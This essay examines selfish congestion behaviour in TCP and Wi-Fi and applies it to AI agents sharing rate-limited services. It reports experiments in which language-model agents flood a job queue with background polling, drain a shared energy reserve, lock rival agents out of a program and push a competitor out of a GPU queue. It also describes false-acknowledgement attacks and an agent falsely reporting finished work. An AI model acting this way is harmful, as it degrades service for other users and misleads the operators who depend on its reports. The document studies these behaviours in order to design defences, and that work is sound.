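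Nagle's argument leaves open how bad things get if every sender follows its own interest. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) studied this with a game in which each TCP sender adjusts its own congestion control to maximize its throughput. It found that selfish senders could reach a reasonably efficient equilibrium if they used an older version of TCP called Reno and the routers used drop-tail queues, which discard new arrivals only when the queue is full. With a newer version, SACK, the equilibria were very inefficient, both with drop-tail queues and with Random Early Detection (RED), under which a router starts dropping some packets before its queue is full.

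The difference is how much a burst of losses slows the sender. According to *Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002), a Reno sender that loses more than a few packets from one window times out and has to restart. Drop-tail queues tend to produce such bursts, so a Reno sender that pushes too hard overfills the queue, loses several packets at once and sits idle until its timer expires. This penalizes greed, although nobody designed it to. A SACK sender can lose many packets from a window and recover without restarting, so pushing too hard slows it little. RED makes losses less bunched, which should soften the penalty for Reno senders too. SACK and RED were improvements for senders that follow the rules, but they also reduced the penalty for sending too fast.

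For SACK, the incentive has a simple formula, which Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, take from the work of Akella's group. If sender *i* adds α*ᵢ* packets to its window per round trip, the others' increases add up to *A*, and the link has capacity *c*, then sender *i* gets

*uᵢ* = *c* × α*ᵢ*/(*A* + α*ᵢ*).

A sender's payoff always rises with αᵢ, the amount by which it increases its window, so each sender always wants a larger increase than it has. If the increase is fixed and senders choose only how much to cut their windows after a loss, in equilibrium they don't cut them at all, which in effect turns congestion control off.

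Yet SACK was spreading across the internet by 2004 and no such collapse had followed. Christin and colleagues suggest that modifying TCP takes effort and the gain may be too small to justify it. If *n* senders all use the normal increase of 1 and one of them raises its own to 1 + *K*, it gains at most *cK*/*n*, a tiny part of the link's capacity *c* when *n* is large. But the sender's normal share is only *c*/*n*, so even *K* = 1 nearly doubles its speed. If the explanation is right, the reason must be that few people can or want to rewrite this part of an operating system. Changing an AI agent's retry loop is much easier, since the loop is often a few lines of the operator's own code.

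Users of TCP can also gain without modifying it. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) considers users who run standard TCP, so that every connection obeys congestion control, but who choose how many connections to open, as download accelerators did at the time. If all connections have the same round-trip time, a user's share of the link equals their share of the connections. Two users with one connection each get half the link each, but if one of them opens nine, that user gets 90%. The only equilibrium is for every user to open as many connections as the system allows. The link stays full, but as the permitted number of connections rises, the number of packets sent for each one that arrives grows without bound. An AI agent can gain in the same way by making parallel calls.

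### Where the argument applies to AI agents

A web API is more like Nagle's queue than like a Wi-Fi channel. When too many requests arrive, the server usually serves as many as it can and refuses the rest, so two agents that both retry constantly don't reduce each other's throughput to zero. Each probably gets a roughly equal share, after many refused requests. The outcome is worse if refusing requests takes up much of the server's time, or if a task needs several services in a row. If an agent gets a result from one overloaded service and the next service refuses its request, the first service's work is wasted, as when a packet crosses one link and the next router drops it.

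**An agent gains by not waiting only if more requests bring it more service.** This happens when agents of different users share a common pool and the server accepts whichever request arrives when a place is free. An agent that retries every second will then find more free places than one that waits 30 seconds. But if the provider gives each account a separate quota and can honour all the quotas at once, it refuses any requests above the quota, and a greedy agent can gain only at the expense of other agents on the same account.

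An agent's extra requests may also hurt a user who wants quick answers, because they lengthen the queue in which the agent itself is waiting. *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari, 2011) models users who share a single server and weigh throughput against delay. The users still ended up in an inefficient equilibrium, and the inefficiency grew at least in proportion to their number. Each user feels only part of the delay that its requests cause, so disliking delay reduces its greed but does not eliminate it.

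**A selfish agent gains by not waiting only if failed attempts do it little harm.** *Patterns of Congestion Collapse* (Kelly, Floyd and Shenker, 2003) calculates how harmful lost packets would have to be to greedy senders to stop them from overloading a shared link. Suppose ten senders exactly fill the link and one of them sends an extra packet. The router must drop one packet, and the chance that it belongs to the greedy sender is about 1/10. On average, the greedy sender gets 0.9 more packets delivered and has 0.1 more dropped, while the other nine senders together lose 0.9 packets. The extra packet is worth sending unless losing a packet harms the sender at least nine times as much as delivering one benefits it. For *n* senders, this threshold is *n* − 1 times.

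Applied to the link with 60 packets a second and ten senders, the formula of Kelly and colleagues gives these equilibria:

| Cost of a lost packet, if a delivered one is worth 1 | Packets each sender sends per second | Share of packets lost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0% |
| 1 | 10.8 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 59.4 | 90% |

If every delivered packet is worth the same, doubling the link's capacity would double the sending rates and leave the losses in the last column unchanged. If each delivered packet is worth less than the one before, as in a logarithmic version that Kelly and colleagues also tried, doubling the capacity halves the penalty per loss that would prevent overload.

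Retrying costs more when an AI agent's LLM reads each error message and decides what to do next, because every attempt then uses tokens that somebody pays for. If ordinary code repeats the request in a loop, an attempt costs almost nothing. Even a retry that uses tokens is unlikely to cost several times what a successful request is worth to the user. Token costs may therefore reduce the number of retries, but with many agents competing they are far below the cost the model requires.

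**Demand must exceed capacity for long enough to matter.** The Wi-Fi and TCP models assume that every sender always has more to send. Many agents have a limited job instead, so greed does less damage. Suppose ten agents each need six requests from a server that handles one per second. If they take turns, the agent that goes first in each round finishes after 51 seconds and the last one after 60. If the first agent makes all six of its requests before the others start, it finishes after 6 seconds. Each of the other nine still finishes when it would have with turn-taking, because the first agent no longer needs its later turns.

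The greedy agent gains 45 seconds in this example, so its incentive not to wait is just as strong. The other agents get their early replies later, which matters if a user is watching the work progress. They also lose more if new greedy agents keep arriving, because the new arrivals take the turns that the early finisher frees up. Some jobs also have no natural stopping point. An agent told to research a topic thoroughly can always run another search, and it may use any capacity it can get.

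**The agent must pursue its user's payoff.** In a game-theoretic equilibrium, each player chooses whatever serves it best. A language model may pass up an obvious gain, as the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment did when they kept to the slower road. It may also take a gain that its user would not have wanted. The size of the payoff alone does not predict its choices, which also depend on its training and instructions.

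Greedy behaviour can still spread without any agent working out an equilibrium. Čagalj and colleagues speculate that compliant stations, left with negligible throughput among cheaters, would eventually all start to cheat. The people who deploy AI agents could cause the same shift. An operator who tries two agents on a busy service and keeps the one that finishes sooner may be choosing the one that doesn't wait, without looking at how it handles a refusal.

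## What language-model agents do when capacity is short

In at least one experiment, AI agents flooded a shared system much as the theory predicts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

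That is about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. One program polling 30 times a second would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, so 22 such programs could send them in an hour. Ordinary code did the polling, so an extra attempt took almost no effort from the agent.

Anthropic's account is only three sentences long. It does not name the model or give the prompt, the number of agents, the number of runs or the system's capacity. Without the capacity, readers cannot tell whether the polling crowded out useful work or the system had room for only 117 jobs anyway. The account also includes no control group, such as agents that polled slowly or had a shared forum. Anthropic suggests a forum as a possible remedy, but in its repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate still settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

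The result may reflect both greed and the agents' tendency to act alike. Anthropic presents it as a failure caused by conformity among similar agents. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Conformity can explain why all the agents polled fast, but not why any of them favored it. Their aim of getting jobs through suggests self-interest. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the agents different models and prompts. If they all still ended up polling fast, the incentive alone would be enough to explain the behavior.

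### Strategies for a shared stock

Willis and colleagues, who proposed the example of assistants sharing an API, had models write their strategies in advance, so testing groups of up to 256 agents took little compute. Each prompt gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini the rules of one of three games and asked for a strategy in plain language. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one. The same model then turned each description into code. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

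Each game lasted 20 rounds. In every round, each player either cooperated or defected, and then learned only how many of the others had cooperated. The games were:

- a public goods game, in which players keep one unit or contribute it, and everyone gets an equal share of twice the total contributed;
- a collective risk game, in which players keep or give up one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half of them give;
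- a common-pool game, in which players harvest a stock that regrows.

In the common-pool game, let *S* be the current stock, *k* its maximum and *n* the number of players. A restrained player takes *S*/(2*n*), and an intensive one takes twice as much. If *c* players are restrained, the harvest leaves *S*′ = *Sc*/(2*n*), which regrows to

min(*S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*k*), *k*).

For four players and a full stock of 16, the possible outcomes of one round are:

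| Players who take double | Stock after the harvest | Stock in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

An empty stock never regrows, so a single round in which everyone takes double ends all future harvests.

The formula also shows why group size matters. A player that takes double from a full stock gains two units at once. If everyone is restrained from then on, that player loses about 0.7 units over the following rounds in a group of four because the stock is smaller, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64 with the same stock per player. The player comes out ahead in both groups if the others don't react, but in the larger group almost all of the damage falls on other players. Similarly, in the public goods game, a contributed unit returns half a unit to its contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

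### What happens when users copy success

Willis and colleagues also modelled how selfish strategies could spread when users copy whatever works best. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, users played in random groups, then each compared payoffs with one other user, whose model and attitude they might copy. The probability of copying was 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the other user's payoff minus one's own, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Selection was weak, since even the largest possible gap raises the probability only from 50% to 73%. Occasional random changes kept all combinations of model and attitude in the population.

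The table gives averages over 100 runs for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

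Cooperation almost disappeared in large groups. In the collective risk game, they scored 23%, no better than the 24% a group would score if nobody contributed.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups preserve cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only collective users. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four has no selfish member. Members of such groups do well, and other users copy them. A group of 64 has only a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of having no selfish member, so collective users almost always share with selfish ones, who earn more.

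The 91% in the common-pool game needs a different explanation, at least in part. By the end, 84% of users had chosen Gemini, and nearly half of those had given it selfish instructions. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies were moderate enough to keep the stock healthy whatever the mix of attitudes. When the researchers made imitation more sensitive to payoffs, welfare in this game rose even though the share of collective users fell. But in groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only 50% welfare even when all of them were collective, while all-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size.

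The results are a warning about incentives, not a forecast for real services. Players had only two options, while a real agent can choose how many requests to send and when. The strategies could react to earlier rounds, but nobody could revise them during a game. Players were anonymous, which ruled out reputations and targeted penalties. An API provider could use both because it sees which account sends each request. The model of imitation also assumes users know one another's payoffs and can switch freely.

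A rate limit also differs from a stock that regrows. An API that serves 60 requests a minute can usually serve 60 in the next minute, no matter how many it has just refused. The common-pool game is a better model of resources that have less capacity after overuse, such as a reserve that needs time to refill or a server that slows down as rejected requests pile up.

### Four agents and a shared energy reserve

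*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) let models make a new decision in every round. Four agents each managed an electricity user with a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. Each agent could store its surplus or add it to a shared reserve, and could switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand. An agent that stored everything and switched nothing off still needed 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh if all four did the same.

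The reserve held up to 60 kWh, started half full and regrew fastest at that level. The researchers changed only the rate of regrowth between the main conditions. When half full, the reserve regained 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round, depending on the condition. The two higher rates could cover the agents' demand indefinitely, while the two lower ones required some saving. Even at the lowest rate, the shortfall was only 1.83 kWh per round, which the agents could have closed if each had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of demand.

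The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply running throughout the run. It warned that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but it did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents could not communicate and were not told that a run had 24 rounds. Each run used four copies of the same model, with ten runs per model and condition. There were 180 runs in total, including those for two extra conditions.

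The table shows how far the reserve was below half full, averaged over all rounds, with rounds at or above half full counted as zero.

| Peak regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents left the reserve intact when that required no sacrifice, but ran it down when they had to save. At the lowest rate, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. They then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases fell in the second half of the run.

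Grok's agents seem not to have cut their use at all. In the first 12 rounds at the lowest rate, they requested 1.11 times the peak regrowth, which is exactly the figure for an agent that stores all its surplus, switches nothing off and requests the rest. GPT's agents requested slightly less, at 1.04 times. This was not greed in the strict sense, because no rule or norm required the agents to take less than they needed. But they rarely held back without being told to, even when a small sacrifice would have helped them later.

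Self-interest does not fully explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish agents would do if they valued each round slightly less than the one before. Selfish agents preserved the reserve in every condition when the discount was 5% per round, but at 10% they depleted it about as badly as Grok's agents did. The models therefore behaved like impatient players, although they may have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve regrows. The calculation is approximate because it considers only agents that stick to fixed proportions for saving and requesting.

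When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort at the lowest rate of regrowth, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

Tests of this kind go back to GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, reviewing the work since then, report that outcomes also depend on whether agents form norms and how power is divided among them. They also report that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail to cooperate even when they would lose nothing by cooperating. In their own experiment, the same agents with the same prompt caused no harm until demand exceeded what the reserve could replace.

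### The user's instruction and the model's disposition

An agent may take too much because its user told it to put its own task first, or because the model tends to do so anyway. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the effect of instructions with five agents sharing a server. The server had 20 units of computing power per round (measured in teraflops), and each agent could request between 2 and 8. If the requests exceeded 20 in total, each agent received

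its request × (20/total requests)².

If all five agents request 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one then requests 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all request 8, each gets 2. Whatever the others do, an agent gets more by requesting 8 than by requesting less, so its incentives alone lead to overload.

The agents had two goals, doing their own task well and avoiding server overload. One prompt ranked their own task first, another ranked avoiding overload first, and a third did not rank the goals. The server lost the most capacity to overload when the prompt ranked the agents' own task first. The other two prompts reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. According to Huang and colleagues, some agents kept refusing to reduce their requests and relied on others to do so.

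Instructions therefore matter, but they don't explain all of the overload, because it persisted among agents whose main goal was to avoid it. The rest could come from the models' dispositions or from the difficulty of guessing what the others would request. The experiment ran each version only three times, for five rounds each, so it gives little idea of how large either effect is.

Another of their experiments shows how agents can exclude a competitor without breaking any rule. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed ten hours on one graphics processor, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. The researchers had told the agents to maximise their own profit. In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage, and each time it moved C. When the option was free, A and C tended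 to take turns and use up all the cheap hours, so B could not finish. A fee of $80 per use made this less common. Because the queueing rule allowed this behaviour, the remedy is a better rule.

To isolate a model's disposition, researchers have to hold the instruction constant and change the model. Willis and colleagues' data allow this. They ran every strategy against all possible sequences of opponents' choices in a shorter game, with four players and seven rounds, and measured how often it cooperated. These are the results for the common-pool game:

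| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |

Changing the instruction changed the cooperation rate by 21 to 52 percentage points. Changing the model under the same collective instruction changed it by up to 34 points, so an operator's choice of model can matter about as much as the instruction. But the cooperation rate is a poor predictor of how well a group will do. Gemini's strategies cooperated least in this test but preserved the stock best in groups of four. Many of the sequences in the test would never occur among players that begin by cooperating.

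Small differences in wording also affected the strategies that models wrote. Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude. In the common-pool game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were more like the selfish ones than like those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who tries to make an agent considerate with a single word may not succeed.

Models also differ in how they act when agents' tasks conflict. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. The agents competed for control of a program, not for capacity, so this is only indirect evidence about greed.

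None of these experiments shows how an agent treats others when its prompt mentions neither the agent's interests nor anyone else's. Many users write such prompts, for example when they ask an agent only to finish a job. Anthropic's job-queue experiment may have come close, but it's impossible to tell without seeing the prompt.

### Software that retries without asking the model

When a server refuses an agent's request, the software that connects the model to other services often handles the refusal itself, so the model may never receive it. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, by default retries up to three times after a rate-limit error. The waits grow exponentially from a base of one second to at most 30 seconds, with jitter. An agent built this way backs off because of its code, regardless of the model's disposition or the user's instruction.

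The software around a well-behaved model can also make it look greedy. LangChain4j, a Java toolkit for language-model applications, automatically retries ordinary calls (*Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, 2026). If a developer wraps such a call in a general-purpose retry library, one retry loop runs inside another and the number of attempts multiplies.

Removing automatic retries doesn't solve the problem either. *HiveMind* reports a test on April 15, 2026 that ran 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one account key. Three crashed after connection failures or a server error, and each had already used about 45,000 tokens. The other eight finished because their requests happened to be spread out. The paper suggests that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all 11 finish.

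The incident shows that agents can fail by giving up too easily, but it doesn't show how they respond to an instruction to wait. *HiveMind*'s larger tests don't show this either, because their agents were scripts programmed to stop at the first unrecoverable error. With ten or more agents and no scheduler, between 72% and 100% of them failed. In one of these tests, 81.8% still failed when the number of simultaneous calls was limited. Automatic retries helped more than any other single measure.

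In some systems the model does decide whether to retry. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models what to do after a tool call timed out, when retrying could duplicate the action and not retrying could leave the task unfinished. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose "retry" 17 to 27 percentage points less often when it was listed first. The test did not involve a crowded server, but if the order of the options can change the decision this much, a model's behaviour after a timeout is weak evidence of whether it is consistently willing to yield.

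Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how deployed agents respond to rate limits, such as how often they retry before the time given in a Retry-After header. API providers could measure this from their logs, since they know what wait they imposed and when the next request came. But to find out why an agent retried early, a researcher would also need to know the prompt, the model and the retry settings, and vary them one at a time.

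## Making the required wait checkable

When a Wi-Fi station transmits after two idle slots, the access point cannot tell whether the station drew a 2 or drew a 20 and cheated. *Selfish MAC Layer Misbehavior in Wireless Networks* (Kyasanur and Vaidya, 2004) points out that one short wait does not prove cheating, because every wait in the contention window is legitimate. Watching a station over many transmissions would reveal a bias, but a mobile station may have left by then. Throughput figures can also miss a cheat, because a station may take only its fair share but get it sooner than the others.

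The receiver can avoid this problem by choosing the wait itself or setting it jointly with the sender. It can then compare each actual wait with the required one.

### A wait that the receiver assigns

Kyasanur and Vaidya's version of Wi-Fi moves the random draw from the sender to the receiver, which in most networks is the access point. The sender picks its own wait only for its first packet. After that, the procedure is:

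1. The receiver draws a random number from 0 to 31 and sends it along with its ordinary replies. This is the assigned wait *B* for the sender's next packet.
2. The receiver counts the idle slots *A* between its acknowledgement and the sender's next request.
3. If *A* < 0.9*B*, the receiver treats the packet as a deviation. The 10% margin allows for counting errors.
4. After a deviation, the receiver adds a penalty to the sender's next random draw. The penalty is the shortfall 0.9*B* − *A* plus an extra amount.
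5. The receiver adds up *B* − *A* over the sender's last five packets, so that long waits offset short ones. If the total exceeds 20 slots, it diagnoses the sender as misbehaving and can refuse its packets or alert an administrator.

The trace below follows a sender that completes only 40% of every assigned wait. It assumes an extra penalty of 5 slots, no collisions and a receiver that counts perfectly.

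| Packet | Random draw | Penalty | Assigned wait | Actual wait | Total shortfall, last five packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 16 | 42 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 16 | 66 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 16 | 90 |

After packet 1, for example, the penalty is 9 − 4 + 5 = 10 slots. The receiver diagnoses the sender at packet 3, when the total passes 20. By packet 4 the cheating no longer benefits the sender, since it waits 16 slots and a compliant sender would have waited 15.

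The long-run effect follows from averages. Let *s* be the fraction of each wait that the sender serves and *e* the extra penalty. The random draw averages 15.5 and the penalty averages (0.9 − *s*)*B* + *e*, so the average assigned wait satisfies *B* = 15.5 + (0.9 − *s*)*B* + *e*. The sender therefore waits, on average,

*sB* = *s*(15.5 + *e*)/(0.1 + *s*).

With *s* = 0.4 and no extra penalty, this is 12.4 slots, less than the 15.5 of a compliant sender. An extra penalty of 5 slots raises it to 16.4. Kyasanur and Vaidya also found that the shortfall alone was too small a penalty. But a sender that serves only 5% of its wait waits only 6.8 slots even with the extra 5, because it ignores most of the penalty as well. Only diagnosis can stop such a sender, and its average shortfall of about 130 slots per packet makes it easy to diagnose.

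In their simulations, eight senders surrounded one receiver at 150 metres, and one of them cheated. Under ordinary Wi-Fi, a cheat that drew its waits from a quarter of the normal range cut the others' throughput by up to half. Under the new scheme, the cheat got no more than its fair share unless it skipped nearly all of its wait.

Diagnosis was less reliable for mild cheating. In Kyasanur and Vaidya's earlier *Detection and Handling of MAC Layer Misbehavior in Wireless Networks*, the receiver correctly diagnosed over 90% of packets from a sender that skipped 80% of its wait, but only about 60% when the sender skipped 40%. Those figures come from runs with other traffic on both sides of the network, where the receiver caught more cheating but made more false diagnoses than in runs without that traffic. In the runs without it, the receiver wrongly diagnosed almost no packets from compliant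 senders, but missed most cheating until the sender skipped more than half its wait.

The false diagnoses arose because the receiver could detect distant transmissions that some senders could not. During these transmissions, the receiver stopped counting idle slots while the sender kept counting down, so an honest sender appeared to return early. The resulting penalties were mostly small, and in networks of 1 to 64 compliant senders, average throughput was about the same as under ordinary Wi-Fi. Counting a slot as busy only when the receiver could decode a transmission removed the false diagnoses in simulation, but made it easier for a careful cheater to avoid diagnosis.

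Kyasanur and Vaidya simulated a cheat that adjusts to the penalties. It skipped a little more of its wait after each packet without a penalty and halved the skipped share after each penalty, much as TCP adjusts its sending rate. It escaped diagnosis most of the time but gained little throughput, because the receiver penalises every deviation it sees, even when the total is below the threshold for diagnosis.

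Collisions need a further rule, because a receiver cannot assign a new wait in reply to a request it never received. After a failed attempt, the sender computes its next wait from a public formula. With a minimum window of 31, the wait after failure is

((5*X* + 2*k* + 1) mod 32)/31 × the current window,

where *k* is the number of the attempt and *X* is the assigned wait plus the sender's identifier, mod 32. If the assigned wait is 10 and the identifier is 7, then *X* is 17. The second attempt has a window of 63, so the sender waits 26/31 × 63, or about 53 slots. The receiver can do the same sum once a request gets through.

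The sender reports the attempt number itself, so it could skip the waits between attempts and claim to have made only one. To test for this, the receiver occasionally ignores a request on purpose and checks that the next one has a higher attempt number. The sender cannot tell these tests from real collisions, and a single wrong number proves that it lied.

### A wait that neither side controls

The scheme shifts control of the wait from the sender to the receiver. An access point run by a network operator may deserve to be trusted with that control, but in an ad hoc network, where devices communicate without a central station, the receiver is just another user. It could give short waits to a sender whose data it wants and long ones to rivals. *Detection and Prevention of MAC Layer Misbehavior in Ad Hoc Networks* (Cárdenas, Radosavac and Baras, 2004) instead proposes that the sender and receiver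 generate the random wait together, using a method Manuel Blum devised for flipping a coin over the telephone.

The method depends on a commitment, a code that fixes a number without revealing it. The receiver makes one with a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The exchange fits into Wi-Fi's usual messages:

1. The sender asks for the channel and includes a fresh random number *n*.
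2. The receiver secretly picks *r* from 0 to 31. With its permission to send, it returns the hash of *r*, *n* and a long random string.
3. The sender picks its own number *r*′ from 0 to 31 and sends it openly with the data.
4. The receiver acknowledges the data and reveals *r* and the random string. The sender recomputes the hash to check that the receiver did not change *r* after seeing *r*′.
5. Both write the two numbers in binary and compare them digit by digit, putting 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the sender's next wait.

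If *r* is 19 (10011) and *r*′ is 6 (00110), the wait is 21 (10101). For any fixed *r*′, the 32 possible values of *r* give 32 different waits, so the wait is uniformly random if *r* is, whatever the sender picks. The same holds with the roles reversed, so only one party needs to be honest. The random string stops the sender from finding *r* by hashing all 32 possibilities, and *n* stops the receiver from preparing a fraudulent commitment in advance.

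The scheme adds only five bits to the data message and 69 to the acknowledgement, although a full-length hash would double the size of the permission message. The receiver still has one advantage because it learns the wait before the sender does. If the wait is unfavorable to it, the receiver can withhold its acknowledgement, and the sender cannot distinguish this from an ordinary loss.

The protocol fails when the sender and receiver collude. Both can choose 00000, which gives a wait of zero and a valid commitment. A neighbour that overhears the whole exchange can recompute the wait and confirm that the sender served it, but cannot show that the numbers were not random. In a simulation by Cárdenas and colleagues, two colluding nodes that always waited zero slots shut a neighbour out of the channel. A long run of zeros would look suspicious, but judging it requires the statistical tests that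 a checkable wait was supposed to make unnecessary.

Receiver-assigned waits have the same weakness, since a receiver can favour a friend or overlook its early returns. Kyasanur and Vaidya suggested that other stations could monitor both the sender and the receiver. These stations could notice unusually short waits or missing penalties, but they might also file false reports.

### Acknowledgements that a receiver cannot fake

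A TCP sender sets its rate based on what the receiver reports. According to slides by Savage, Cardwell and colleagues for *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, a web server can easily send too fast but has little reason to. Someone loading a web page has a reason to want more speed, but seems unable to get it because a receiver only receives data.

A receiver can make a sender transmit faster by sending false acknowledgements. Suppose a packet and its acknowledgement take 100 milliseconds to make the round trip, and the receiver sends each acknowledgement 50 milliseconds early, before the packet has arrived. The sender measures a 50-millisecond round trip. It then adds a packet to its window twice as often and sends each window in half the time, so its rate grows four times as fast. If the receiver also acknowledges packets that were lost, the sender never detects the congestion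 and never halves its window. Savage and colleagues (1999) showed that simple attacks by a receiver could make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast, even though the sender followed the rules.

Their remedy is for the sender to put a random number, called a nonce, in each packet so that the receiver can prove it got the packet. To acknowledge a series of packets, the receiver has to return the sum of their nonces. If three packets carry 58, 13 and 91, the correct sum is 162. A receiver that missed the second packet can compute only 149 from the other two, and would have to guess the missing 13. Savage and colleagues wrote that, with this change, misbehaving can only slow a receiver's own transfer, so the receiver has no incentive to try it.

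The internet did not adopt their change. In a related experiment, the IETF also tried using a nonce to catch receivers that conceal routers' congestion warnings. It ended the experiment in 2017 with the notice *Change RFC 3540 "Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces" to Historic*, which states that the nonce worked as specified but never came into wide use.

QUIC, a newer protocol that is replacing TCP for much web traffic, has a simpler check. The sender numbers its packets and can skip a number at random. A receiver that acknowledges the skipped number is claiming to have received a packet that was never sent, and the sender can close the connection. The standard permits this check but does not require it. *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers* (Navarre and Bonaventure, 2025) tested 16 server programs and found that 11 did not skip numbers.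 By sending false acknowledgements, a client on a 5-megabit-per-second link got some of them to send over 200 times faster than they should have.

That client was an attacker rather than a greedy user, because its link could not deliver the extra data. A greedy user would gain on a shared link where a fast sender could crowd out other people's traffic. Navarre and Bonaventure needed only 187 new lines of code to add both number skipping and a check for impossible acknowledgements to one server program. The patched server skipped a number at most once per 131,072 packets and took 17 seconds to catch the client. The IETF presentation *Opportunistic ACKs* reported that most QUIC servers now support skipping and showed that false acknowledgements still worked against TCP on Linux.

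AI agents can similarly exploit a service that relies on their reports. If a job queue releases new work when an agent reports finishing its last batch, the agent can report early to claim more. The queue could instead require a value that appears only in the finished output.

### A retry ticket for AI agents

A web server already has most of what it needs to check the waits it imposes, and some standards partly use this. *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) covers devices such as smart televisions, which repeatedly check with a server whether their owner has used another device to approve a login. The server gives the device a code and a minimum interval between requests, five seconds by default. If the server replies "slow_down", the device must add five seconds to that wait and all later ones.

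Mobile networks also assign waits. Under 3GPP's *General NAS level congestion control*, part of the 5G standard, an overloaded network can reject a phone's request and give it a back-off time. Until that time is up, the phone may not send new requests of this type, except in cases such as emergency calls. The network should choose the times so that the phones do not all retry at once.

The closest example for AI agents is the *Tasks* extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The extension, which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to the July 2026 specification, lets a server accept a long job and tell the agent how often to check on it. Agents should respect the interval, and servers may limit those that check sooner. An agent has little to gain by checking early, because the job is already under way, but it would have more to gain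 if an early return could win a scarce place.

A retry ticket would cover that case. The following design is an illustration, not an existing standard:

1. At 12:00:00, an overloaded server refuses a request and draws a random wait of 30 seconds.
2. It returns a ticket with the agent's account, the earliest return time (12:00:30), an expiry time and a serial number. It signs the ticket with a secret key, so any change to the ticket makes the signature invalid.
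3. The agent sends the ticket with its next request.
4. The server checks the signature, the account and the time, and that nobody has used the ticket before.
5. If the agent is on time, the server admits it ahead of requests without tickets. If it returns at 12:00:10, the server refuses it and adds the missing 20 seconds to its next wait.

Tickets must take priority over new requests, or an agent could ignore its ticket and submit a new request instead. During an overload, the provider should respond to a request without a ticket only by issuing one. The signature lets any of a provider's servers check the wait without a shared list of refusals, although the servers still need a shared record of used tickets. A provider with one server could store each account's return time instead of using a signature.

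This check should produce fewer false alarms than the Wi-Fi check. A Wi-Fi receiver has to estimate which slots the sender detected as idle, while a web server reads its own clock when it refuses a request and again when the agent returns. Network delays can only lengthen the measured gap, so an agent that waits 30 seconds after receiving the refusal cannot appear early unless its timer runs fast. The server should state the wait as a duration as well as a clock time, since the agent's clock may be wrong.

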